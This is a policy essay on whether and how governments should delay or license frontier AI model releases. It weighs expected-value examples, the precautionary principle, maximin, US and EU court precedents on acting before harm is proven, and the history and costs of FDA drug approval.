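A small increase in capability also matters more when many people gain it. If a release gave 10,000 malicious people a 1-in-100,000 chance each of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a trial with 153 participants could not detect a change that small, so its null result doesn't show whether the danger is acceptable.

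### If an equivalent model appears abroad

An American law wouldn't stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights in China, and Americans could download them. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model within months, a control on American developers mostly delays access to the capability, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it.

Suppose that attackers with a new model could do $1 billion of damage a month until defenders fixed the flaws it finds, and that defenders need five months with the model to fix them. If an American developer published the weights immediately, the damage would be $5 billion. If the law instead limited the developer to hosted access with effective safeguards, and an equivalent Chinese open model appeared six months later, defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers had such a model. If the Chinese model appeared after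 four months, the damage would be $1 billion. But if defenders did nothing until it appeared, the same $5 billion of damage would occur later.

A control that also kept the model from defenders could backfire. If it delayed all access by two months and the Chinese model still arrived at six, defenders would have only four months, and $1 billion of damage would follow. Giving software companies and hospitals early access during the review would avoid this. The delay would also do less harm if the Chinese developer planned to distill the American model, because the Chinese release would then be delayed too.

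Defenders differ in how quickly they can respond. Browser makers can ship a fix within days, but a critic of open release in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. According to the article, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't yet cover open models.

In biology, a few months is short compared with the time needed to develop vaccines or get DNA sellers worldwide to screen their orders. Delay can still help if those defenses are coming anyway. If they were three years away, keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation for six months would cut the period in which people could use it against an unprepared population by a sixth. If nobody was building the defenses, the delay would only postpone the danger.

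## Can withholding a capability do irreversible harm too?

Withholding a model can also cause irreversible harm. If a patient dies during a cyberattack that a better tool would have prevented, releasing the tool later can't reverse the death. The worked example counted this harm as the first period's lost benefit, but the figure of 10 units was only an assumption. Critics of mandatory controls think the actual loss is often greater, and that the controls may be hard to remove.

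### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under the Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

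*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) makes the same case. The strong version would bar a developer from publishing a model that might help criminals break into hospitals, and would also bar a regulator from withholding one that might help hospitals keep them out.

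Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear answers only because people consider only some of the consequences. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An attack that used a newly released model would have victims and make the news, whereas nobody would report the attacks that a withheld model would have prevented. Officials therefore have a reason to delay releases too long. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay, criticizes Sunstein's own proposals but agrees that his critique of the principle has merit.

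But the case for acting before an irreversible release doesn't depend on the strong version. The worked example counted losses on both sides, and waiting was still the better choice. Publishing weights also exposes the world to misuse for as long as copies exist, while the losses from withholding them grow week by week, and a regulator can stop that growth by ending the hold. This difference favors short holds, but it disappears if a hold has no end date.

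### Defenders without tools

Security professionals argued against withholding in June 2026, after an export control directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter of protest that nearly 150 security leaders signed (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signers argued that programmers and security teams need AI to find and fix flaws faster than the country's adversaries (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

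AI Village helped draft the letter and has run public tests of AI safeguards. Its statement, *On Fable and Export Controls*, says that attackers are exploiting flaws increasingly quickly after someone reports them, and that many independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up.

In the worked example, a larger benefit to defenders would raise the cost of waiting. Let B be the benefit in the first period, and leave the other numbers unchanged. Releasing the model immediately is worth

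B + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = B − 5

Waiting for a perfect test is still worth 9, because the public goes without the model in the first period whatever B is. Immediate release is therefore better if B exceeds 14, which is 40% more than the 10 assumed in the original example. B could easily be that high if defenders were racing to fix flaws before attackers got an equivalent model.

The best reply is to let defenders use the model during the test. Suppose B is 16, so immediate release is worth 11. Waiting is worth 9 plus whatever benefit trusted users get from the model in the meantime, assuming they don't misuse or leak it. Waiting is better if that benefit is more than 2 units, an eighth of the total. A few large software companies might manage that, since one fix can protect millions of users. The open-source developers AI Village describes are the most likely to miss out, since many aren't US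 citizens and may not be on any government's list of trusted partners.

The letter is also weaker evidence against controls before release than it may seem. Its signatories objected to the sudden removal of tools already in use. They asked for democratic rule-making and transparent enforcement, with time to fix problems, and AI Village accepts that governments may regulate AI. Removing a model that people depend on probably disrupts their work more than delaying its launch would, which is a reason to resolve doubts before release. But AI Village also warns that no frontier model could resist every jailbreak. An approval rule that required this would amount to a ban on frontier models.

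To estimate B, researchers would need to know what defenders can do with a new model that they can't do with the next best one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the company's other models stayed available, so its customers lost only what Fable 5 could do that those models couldn't. AI Village doesn't estimate how many flaws went unfixed as a result. Researchers could compare how quickly similar software projects fixed serious flaws before and during the shutdown. Better still, a developer could give early access to a random half of the projects that applied for it.

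### What only use can reveal

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if somebody learns something in the meantime. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, much as electricity did. They agree with the scholars Marchant and Stevens that *ex ante* rules suit AI poorly, because the risks are difficult to identify before deployment. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know all the ways people will use it.

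If they are right, laboratory tests will miss many dangerous models. With B back at 10, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the test misses about 29% of dangerous models.

A limited release could provide the missing information. Suppose that a developer offers hosted access to a few thousand people for one period, which produces 3 units of benefit. If the model is dangerous, it does 15 units of harm in that time, but the developer always notices and withdraws it. The preview is then worth

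3 − 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5

This is better than the 5 units from immediate release, and slightly better than waiting for a perfect laboratory test. Previews can also miss dangerous models, but this one would still be better than immediate release unless it missed more than about 39% of them.

A preview may still be a poor way to discover deliberate misuse, because hospitals and software companies don't behave like criminals. The developer would also need to hire people to attack the safeguards. The argument for learning from use is weakest for biological weapons, where a mistake could do the most harm. Nobody should rely on ordinary use to reveal that danger, since the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

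Comparing pre-release test results with what happens after release would show how much the tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor say that remarkably little is known about how malicious people use AI. The AI Incident Database, for example, draws on news reports, so it contains mostly what journalists noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor AI use and failures, and to count the better evidence a policy produces as one of its benefits when comparing policies. A law on pre-release testing could require developers to report incidents after release, so that regulators learn which tests predicted real problems and drop the others.

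### Powers that outlast the danger

A licensing system could itself be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on who may build or distribute powerful AI to concentrate the market in a few companies. If many applications rely on one model, a weakness in it affects all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at those companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires.

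Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, worries more about political abuse. Once release requires government permission, officials can use that permission as leverage. Castro's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's frontier models.

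A government might also keep asking for more power. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that because rivals can match leading models within months, a government trying to keep a capability rare would have to restrict open weights and then even hosted access. They compare this with past controls on encryption software. The US government restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

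The encryption case supports both sides. The government tried to restrict a technology that turned out to be very useful, which should make legislators wary of doing the same to AI. But the government eventually removed the controls, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Other government powers have lasted longer. According to the same essay, terrorism with dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance, which the country accepted. A licensing system might last too, particularly if companies with licenses lobbied to keep it.

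Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June directive arguably did all three, while a screening law passed by Congress would do only the first two. Rejecting such a law wouldn't necessarily keep the government from stopping releases, because it has already stopped one without a licensing law. Congress could limit the power by naming the dangers that justify a hold, requiring published reasons, allowing court appeals and giving the law an expiration date. Officials could still abuse the power, but these limits would make abuse harder to hide.

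### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to misuse than try to keep capabilities scarce. Their examples include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They call many of these policies "no regret" because they would be useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much more dangerous. They also support open releases, though more cautiously, and admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

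This approach is appealing because nobody has to know the probability of a catastrophe to use it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has neither a useful record nor a precise model, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This seriously weakens the worked example, which simply assumed that one model in ten was dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that will be helpful, or at least harmless, even if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong.

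But resilience takes time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's efforts so far as underwhelming. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were still calling for defense against AI-enabled hacking to become "an immediate leadership priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing before deployment, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. A short hold could therefore be part of a resilience policy. A two-week hold with early access for defenders causes little loss if the model turns out to be harmless, so it comes much closer to meeting their own standard than requiring approval for every frontier model with no deadline.

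Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defenses against biological attacks, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, also work against terrorists who use AI. This is true of each attempt, but AI may increase the number of attempts. A defense that stops 99 out of 100 attempts lets one through when 100 people try and ten when 1,000 do. Stronger defenses and fewer capable attackers are therefore both useful.

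### When nobody knows the probability

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers what regulators should do when they can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. One approach is the maximin rule, under which they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems wiser.

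Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner would apply the rule only when there are no reliable probabilities, the bad outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. The threat must also be credible.

Applied literally to the worked example, maximin has a surprising result:

| Choice | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no recall possible | 20 | −130 |
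| Wait for an imperfect test, then release if the model passes | 10 | −140 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Maximin supports a permanent ban on the model rather than a test before release. It even ranks immediate release above waiting for the test, because the test could clear a dangerous model, and the public would then suffer the same disaster after enjoying less of the benefit. Maximin also has the same problem as the strong precautionary principle. If withholding the model could lead to a loss of 200 units, perhaps because defenders failed to stop an attack on a power grid, maximin would require immediate release.

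In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive under some conditions. The 2024 essay points out that a society could spend so much on preventing catastrophes of unknown probability that it had nothing left to prevent very bad events with a 90% chance of happening. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety.

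Sunstein still accepts maximin in some cases. The rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options' benefits don't differ hugely, and following the rule sacrifices fairly little. He also concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he mentions AI as a possible case. A brief hold on publishing a model's weights fits these conditions much better than a ban on the model.

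*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that officials can't avoid judging probabilities. Someone who crosses a road acts as if an accident were unlikely, and an official who allows a release makes a similar judgment. The paper therefore recommends that agencies compare costs and benefits even for catastrophes. Because the result can depend on a guess about a tiny probability, it also recommends that agencies explain their reasoning in words rather than rely on the numbers alone.

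A regulator can sometimes decide from a range of probabilities, using what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. In the original worked example, waiting for a perfect test was better if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded about 7%. The regulator should therefore order a hold if experts put that chance between 10% and 30%, but not if they put it between 1% and 5%. A range of 1% to 30% doesn't settle the question, so the regulator would then have to consider how bad the worst case is and what would be lost by waiting.

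### Which controls survive the objections

Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that forbids release whenever serious harm is possible. The harm to defenders, the limits of testing and the danger of a permanent licensing power together make a strong case against requiring approval for every frontier model. None of these objections defeats a narrower control on models that officials have specific evidence to worry about. Developers could offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, so that defenders could use the model while testing continued. If testing couldn't reveal the feared danger, though, a hold would need another purpose, such as giving defenders time to fix flaws.

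Any hold should also have a deadline, to limit both the harm from delay and the government's power over the developer. Some dangers will remain when the deadline passes, as they did after Z.ai's short hold on GLM-5.3. A law could let the regulator extend a hold but require stronger evidence of danger each time.

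## How much proof do courts require before government may prevent a harm?

A regulator that blocks a model before anyone has been hurt may have to defend the decision in court. The judges will look at what the statute requires the regulator to show, and then at whether the evidence supports the regulator's conclusion, rather than decide for themselves whether the model is dangerous. The closest guidance comes from older cases about leaded gasoline, benzene, nuclear waste and animal feed, in which officials also had to act before the science was complete.

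### How likely the harm must be

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high doses, or that about 90% of the lead in the air came from cars. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, so scientists struggled to show how much harm the lead from cars was doing. The manufacturers argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm.

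In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it, so a power to act against danger allows action before any injury. It required only a "significant risk" and declined to set a minimum probability, because danger can come from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as from a greater risk of a lesser harm. This reasoning resembles the worked example, which multiplied the probability of harm by its size.

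The majority relied on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The idea that swallowing the fibers caused cancer was "an acceptable but unproved medical theory". A federal appeals court still ordered the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was somewhat remote.

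The lead manufacturers also argued that car emissions had to be dangerous "in and of themselves". The D.C. Circuit let the EPA consider them together with the other lead people absorb, if the emissions added significantly to the total. An AI developer would probably argue similarly that its model adds little to what other models already offer. Under the court's approach, a regulator could answer that the combined danger matters, but it would still have to show that this model contributed significantly.

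Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court required more proof under a different statute in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but the evidence at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best". The study that best supported OSHA found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been normal. The researchers didn't consider this proof, because all three workers had probably been exposed to other suspect chemicals. The new limit would have required about $266 million in equipment and reduced the exposure of about 35,000 workers.

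OSHA filled the gap with a general policy of presuming that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage. The Court struck down the rule, again by five votes to four. OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers with a significant risk, and "safe" did not mean free of all risk. Justice Stevens added that the agency had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not", though only two other justices joined that part.

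OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, but the harm itself didn't have to be likely. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapor would be fatal might well count as significant, whereas a one-in-a-billion chance from a drink of chlorinated water could not. OSHA didn't have to calculate the risk exactly, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

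*Benzene* and *Ethyl* could lead to different results. Suppose a model either creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak that kills a million people or adds no risk at all. If the evidence makes the first possibility 60% likely, the regulator would probably satisfy both tests. At 30%, the model probably adds no risk, so the regulator could lose under *Benzene*. It might still win under *Ethyl*, because the overall chance of the outbreak is 3 in 10,000 and the expected loss is 300 lives. The regulator could reply that a 3-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths is itself a significant risk. *Benzene* doesn't settle this, because the cancers feared in that case would have struck workers separately rather than all at once.

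Congress can avoid much of the problem by how it words a statute. Stevens noted that Congress had already made companies prove safety for some toxic substances. In 1977, the year after *Ethyl*, Congress rewrote parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Congress can also decide how much costs should matter. In the 1981 cotton dust case, the Supreme Court held that once OSHA had found a significant risk from a toxic material, it didn't have to weigh costs against benefits, because Congress had already done so.

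### How closely judges check the science

Courts are more lenient about an agency's predictions than about its reading of a statute. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to account for radioactive waste when it licensed power plants, although the country had nowhere to store the waste permanently. It told its licensing boards to assume that the waste would go into a sealed salt repository and that nothing would leak.

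The commission's staff had studied how water might enter the repository, for example after an earthquake or a meteor strike, and modeled where the contaminated water would flow. They concluded that all but the least probable events would have small consequences. The commission called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". To balance this optimism, it assumed elsewhere in its calculations that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed.

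In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption 8–0. The Court said that judges must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its own expertise "at the frontiers of science". The commission had disclosed the uncertainties and given reasons for thinking they wouldn't change any licensing decision.

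This deference protected an assumption that favored the industry. A regulator that cleared a dangerous model after careful review could rely on the same deference as one that blocked it. The case is also a weaker precedent for blocking a product than it may appear, because the environmental statute required the commission only to consider and disclose the effects of its decisions.

Deference doesn't excuse an agency from gathering and analyzing evidence. In *Ethyl*, the record ran to more than 10,000 pages. The EPA had calculated how much lead people absorb from the air, compared blood samples within cities, and drawn on two laboratory experiments with volunteers. No single study settled the question, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that many inconclusive studies pointing the same way could be enough. The court said it might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate lead, but it would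 not have accepted a decision based on "hunches or wild guesses".

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice, set out in *Chevron* (1984), of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The *Ethyl* court, which ruled before *Chevron*, also gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". A court today would not owe the EPA that deference, but it might reach the same result, because the *Ethyl* majority also thought the EPA's reading was the plain meaning of the words.

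*Loper Bright* left in place courts' deference to agencies on facts and policy. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over the environmental review of a railroad in Utah, where it relied on *Baltimore Gas* in telling lower courts to defer to an agency's predictions and factual judgments. Courts should therefore still defer to an agency's finding that a model would help novices, but they would not defer to its view that a vaguely worded statute allows it to block the model. The major questions doctrine may also require clear authorization from Congress for a power this large. *Loper Bright* accepts that Congress may expressly leave some judgments to an agency, so a statute could let the regulator decide which risks are significant.

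Courts can still demand a thorough explanation from an agency. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan to cut air pollution that crosses state lines because it found that the EPA had probably failed to explain whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. An AI regulator that ignored a serious objection from a developer could lose for the same reason, even if it was right about the danger.

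### When someone asks a court to act immediately

Courts use a stricter test when a party asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies during the lawsuit. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because they said the sonar injured whales and dolphins. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The lower courts had said a "possibility" of irreparable harm could be enough for an injunction if the groups had a strong case.

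The Supreme Court called this too lenient. Someone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, that they will probably win the case, and that both the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the order. The groups lost mainly on the last two points, because the Court thought the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the animals. The Court also considered it relevant that sonar training wasn't a new activity with completely unknown effects. Releasing a new kind of AI model might be such an activity.

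*Winter* limits when judges can restrict someone's conduct before finding it illegal. Congress writes the laws, so it can still guard against harms that are only possible, even a remote catastrophe, if it thinks the protection is worth the burden. In *Baltimore Gas*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it was up to Congress, the agencies it empowers, the states and ultimately the public to decide whether to proceed with nuclear power despite its uncertain effects. For ordinary economic laws, the Constitution requires only a rational basis.

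The *Winter* test still matters in practice because it puts the burden on whoever asks for the court's help. Without a law on releases, the government might have to ask a judge to stop a developer, with good evidence of likely harm. Under a law that lets an agency put a release on hold, the developer has to ask the judge to lift the hold. If the judge lifted it and the developer published the weights, the government would gain little by winning the case later.

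A European judge faced a similar choice in 1999, when two drug companies asked the court to suspend a ban on certain antibiotics in animal feed until their case was decided. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge refused because a risk to human medicine couldn't be ruled out and the consequences would be very serious. That standard is much lower than "likely", but the European companies wanted to remove a precaution, whereas the American environmental groups wanted to impose one.

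### Precaution in European law

American courts look for precaution in the wording of each statute, but in the European Union it is also a general legal principle. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) notes that the principle now extends to public health and consumer safety. The treaty doesn't define the principle, so the courts have had to decide how much it permits.

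The weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle differ mostly in who bears the burden of proof. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, reproduced in LSU Law's *The Precautionary Principle*, states should apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", and the government has to justify what it does. *Ethyl* is close to this weak version. OSHA's cancer policy resembled the strong version because it required industry to prove that an exposure was safe. *Benzene* allowed the burden to be placed on industry only if Congress had clearly chosen to do so.

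The leading European case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the final ruling on an EU ban on antibiotics in animal feed. Farmers had long fed animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, so that related medicines would stop working. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these additives, although nobody had proved the link to human resistance. The EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence that one of them, virginiamycin, posed a risk to recommend withdrawing it.

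The court upheld the ban anyway, but it set conditions, which Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) describes in a reprint of the court's press release. Before acting, the authorities must obtain a scientific risk assessment that is as thorough as the urgency allows. They must normally consult the relevant scientific committee, but they may depart from its advice after carefully and impartially examining the matter, including the committee's reasons. Politicians, rather than the scientists who assess the risk, decide how much risk is acceptable.

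According to the case note *Precautionary Principle*, authorities don't need "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but they can't rely on a "purely hypothetical approach" or on mere conjecture. They also can't insist on zero risk. They may consider whether the harm could be reversed when deciding what risk is acceptable, so irreversibility is directly part of the legal test.

A second company, Alpharma, made another of the banned antibiotics, bacitracin zinc. The scientific committee had never given an opinion on that product, but the court upheld the ban because the authorities had enough evidence about other antibiotics in the same class. An AI regulator might similarly use results from one model to justify a hold on another with nearly the same abilities. The argument would be weaker if the second model had different safeguards or training data.

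European courts also require proportionality. A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, be no stricter than an equally effective alternative, and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. But where EU institutions have broad discretion, judges normally intervene only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. In the antibiotics cases, the court found that protecting human health justified the bans despite the uncertainty. American courts have no equivalent rule for every health regulation, so the role of costs depends more on the statute.

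Courts can also use the precautionary principle against a lenient regulator. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion. In 2007 an EU court annulled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden objected to how the European Commission had assessed its dangers. An EU regulator that cleared an AI model despite unanswered evidence of danger might therefore lose in court, whereas an American regulator could cite *Baltimore Gas* in its defense.

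### A model that might help someone make a weapon

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. Novices who use the model do much better on written questions about handling viruses, and the model itself outscores most experts. Nobody has shown that it would help a novice in a real laboratory, and the trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit on the core tasks. An agency blocks the release under a statute that lets it block models that pose a "significant risk" of helping someone cause mass deaths.

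The agency's position would resemble OSHA's in *Benzene*, where OSHA had strong evidence about high exposures but little about the lower exposure it wanted to ban. The AI agency has strong evidence about the model's written answers, but little about whether they would help someone make a weapon. To get that evidence, it could ask virologists which steps beginners usually fail at, then run harmless experiments to test whether the model gets beginners past those steps. It should also test a version of the model that it has trained not to refuse requests.

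The agency would also have to address the evidence against it. It could fairly answer that the laboratory trial was small and used older models. Its case would be weaker if an equally capable open model were already available, because blocking one of two equivalent models might not reduce the hazard much. In a separate opinion in *Benzene*, Justice Powell wrote that OSHA had to show both that the hazard was significant and that a lower limit would significantly reduce it.

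These are predictions of how each test would apply, assuming that the agency had followed the required procedures:

| What the agency's record contains | Statute read as in *Benzene* | Statute read as in *Ethyl* | EU law after *Pfizer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible story about a terrorist using the model | Block fails | Block fails | Block fails |
| Large gains on written tests, with no link to laboratory work | Block probably fails | Could go either way | Could go either way |
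| The same gains, plus expert evidence that the model solves problems that stop novices | Block probably survives | Block survives | Block survives if proportionate |
| The same evidence, but an equivalent open model is already available | Block probably fails | Block is doubtful | Block is doubtful |

In the EU, the agency would need an independent scientific assessment, but the assessors wouldn't have to agree with its decision. Proportionality would be harder to show. If the developer could offer hosted access with effective safeguards, a ban on every form of release would be difficult to defend. Delaying only the release of the weights, with a date set for reviewing new evidence, would be easier to defend. This approach would also help in an American court, since the judges in *Ethyl* and the Lake Superior case both noted that the restrictions took effect gradually.

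Some of the evidence would be unsafe to publish, because explaining exactly how the model helps could help someone make a weapon. The agency could give the details to the judges and the developer under seal and publish a summary. But it would still have to show the judges its test results and reasoning, since they could not uphold a conclusion they had no way to check.

Congress could require the developer to prove that the model is safe enough. The agency could then block the model if the developer's evidence was inadequate, without having to prove a significant risk itself. All of this assumes that the court treats the release like the sale of a product. If it treated publishing the weights as speech, the government would face a much tougher test.

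## What does the approval of medicines show?

Medicines are the best-studied products that companies can't sell without a regulator's approval, and advocates of a similar rule for AI often cite them. Carpenter (2024) recounts in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a licensing system under which models would have to be "safe before sale". Drug approval also has a long record, so economists have been able to estimate its costs.

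### Two disasters and two laws

Doctors had safely prescribed sulfanilamide as a tablet and a powder. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold it as an elixir, dissolved in a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, as Ballentine (1981) notes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, but the law didn't require any. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it.

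A bill to replace the old law had stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. The deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938, with a safety review added.

That law was still in force when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked the application because the testing was inadequate. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took these tablets early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

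Congress responded in 1962 by giving the FDA control over testing in humans and ending automatic approval. It also required companies to prove that a new drug worked. That requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on expensive drugs of doubtful value and had little to do with thalidomide. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who argue that even the 1962 rules wouldn't have kept thalidomide off the American market.

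The best-known success of American drug control, keeping thalidomide off the market, happened under a screening rule and depended on an unusually stubborn reviewer. The American victims took the drug at a stage that resembles an AI developer's limited preview, so a rule that covered only the public launch would not have protected them.

### How a drug gets approved

Before testing a new drug in people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the human trials. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits all the evidence in an application, and cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

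The company bears the burden of proof throughout. It must provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, which takes a lot of paperwork. Seidman gives the example of Parke-Davis, a drug company that submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968.

After approval, the FDA can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. These later duties are harder to enforce because a company that already has its approval has less reason to hurry. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies.

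The FDA also has faster routes. Under accelerated approval, it can approve a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product if it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. Covid-19 vaccines first reached Americans this way. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) judged the net benefits of accelerating them to be unprecedented.

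### What the 1962 rules cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the drop was due to the new rules, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, built a model of drug introductions from data for 1948 to 1962:

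new drugs in a year = k × (number of drugs companies want on the market − number already there)

The number of new drugs that companies wanted depended on recent prescription sales and spending on doctors. The best fit for k was about 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

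Peltzman then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid for the new drugs and what they did pay. Each year's new drugs provided $51.9 million of surplus annually before 1962 and only $9.9 million afterward. Because patients use a drug for many years, the total loss on each year's drugs was about $420 million. The rules also saved money that people would have wasted on useless drugs, but Peltzman found that this saving was small. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

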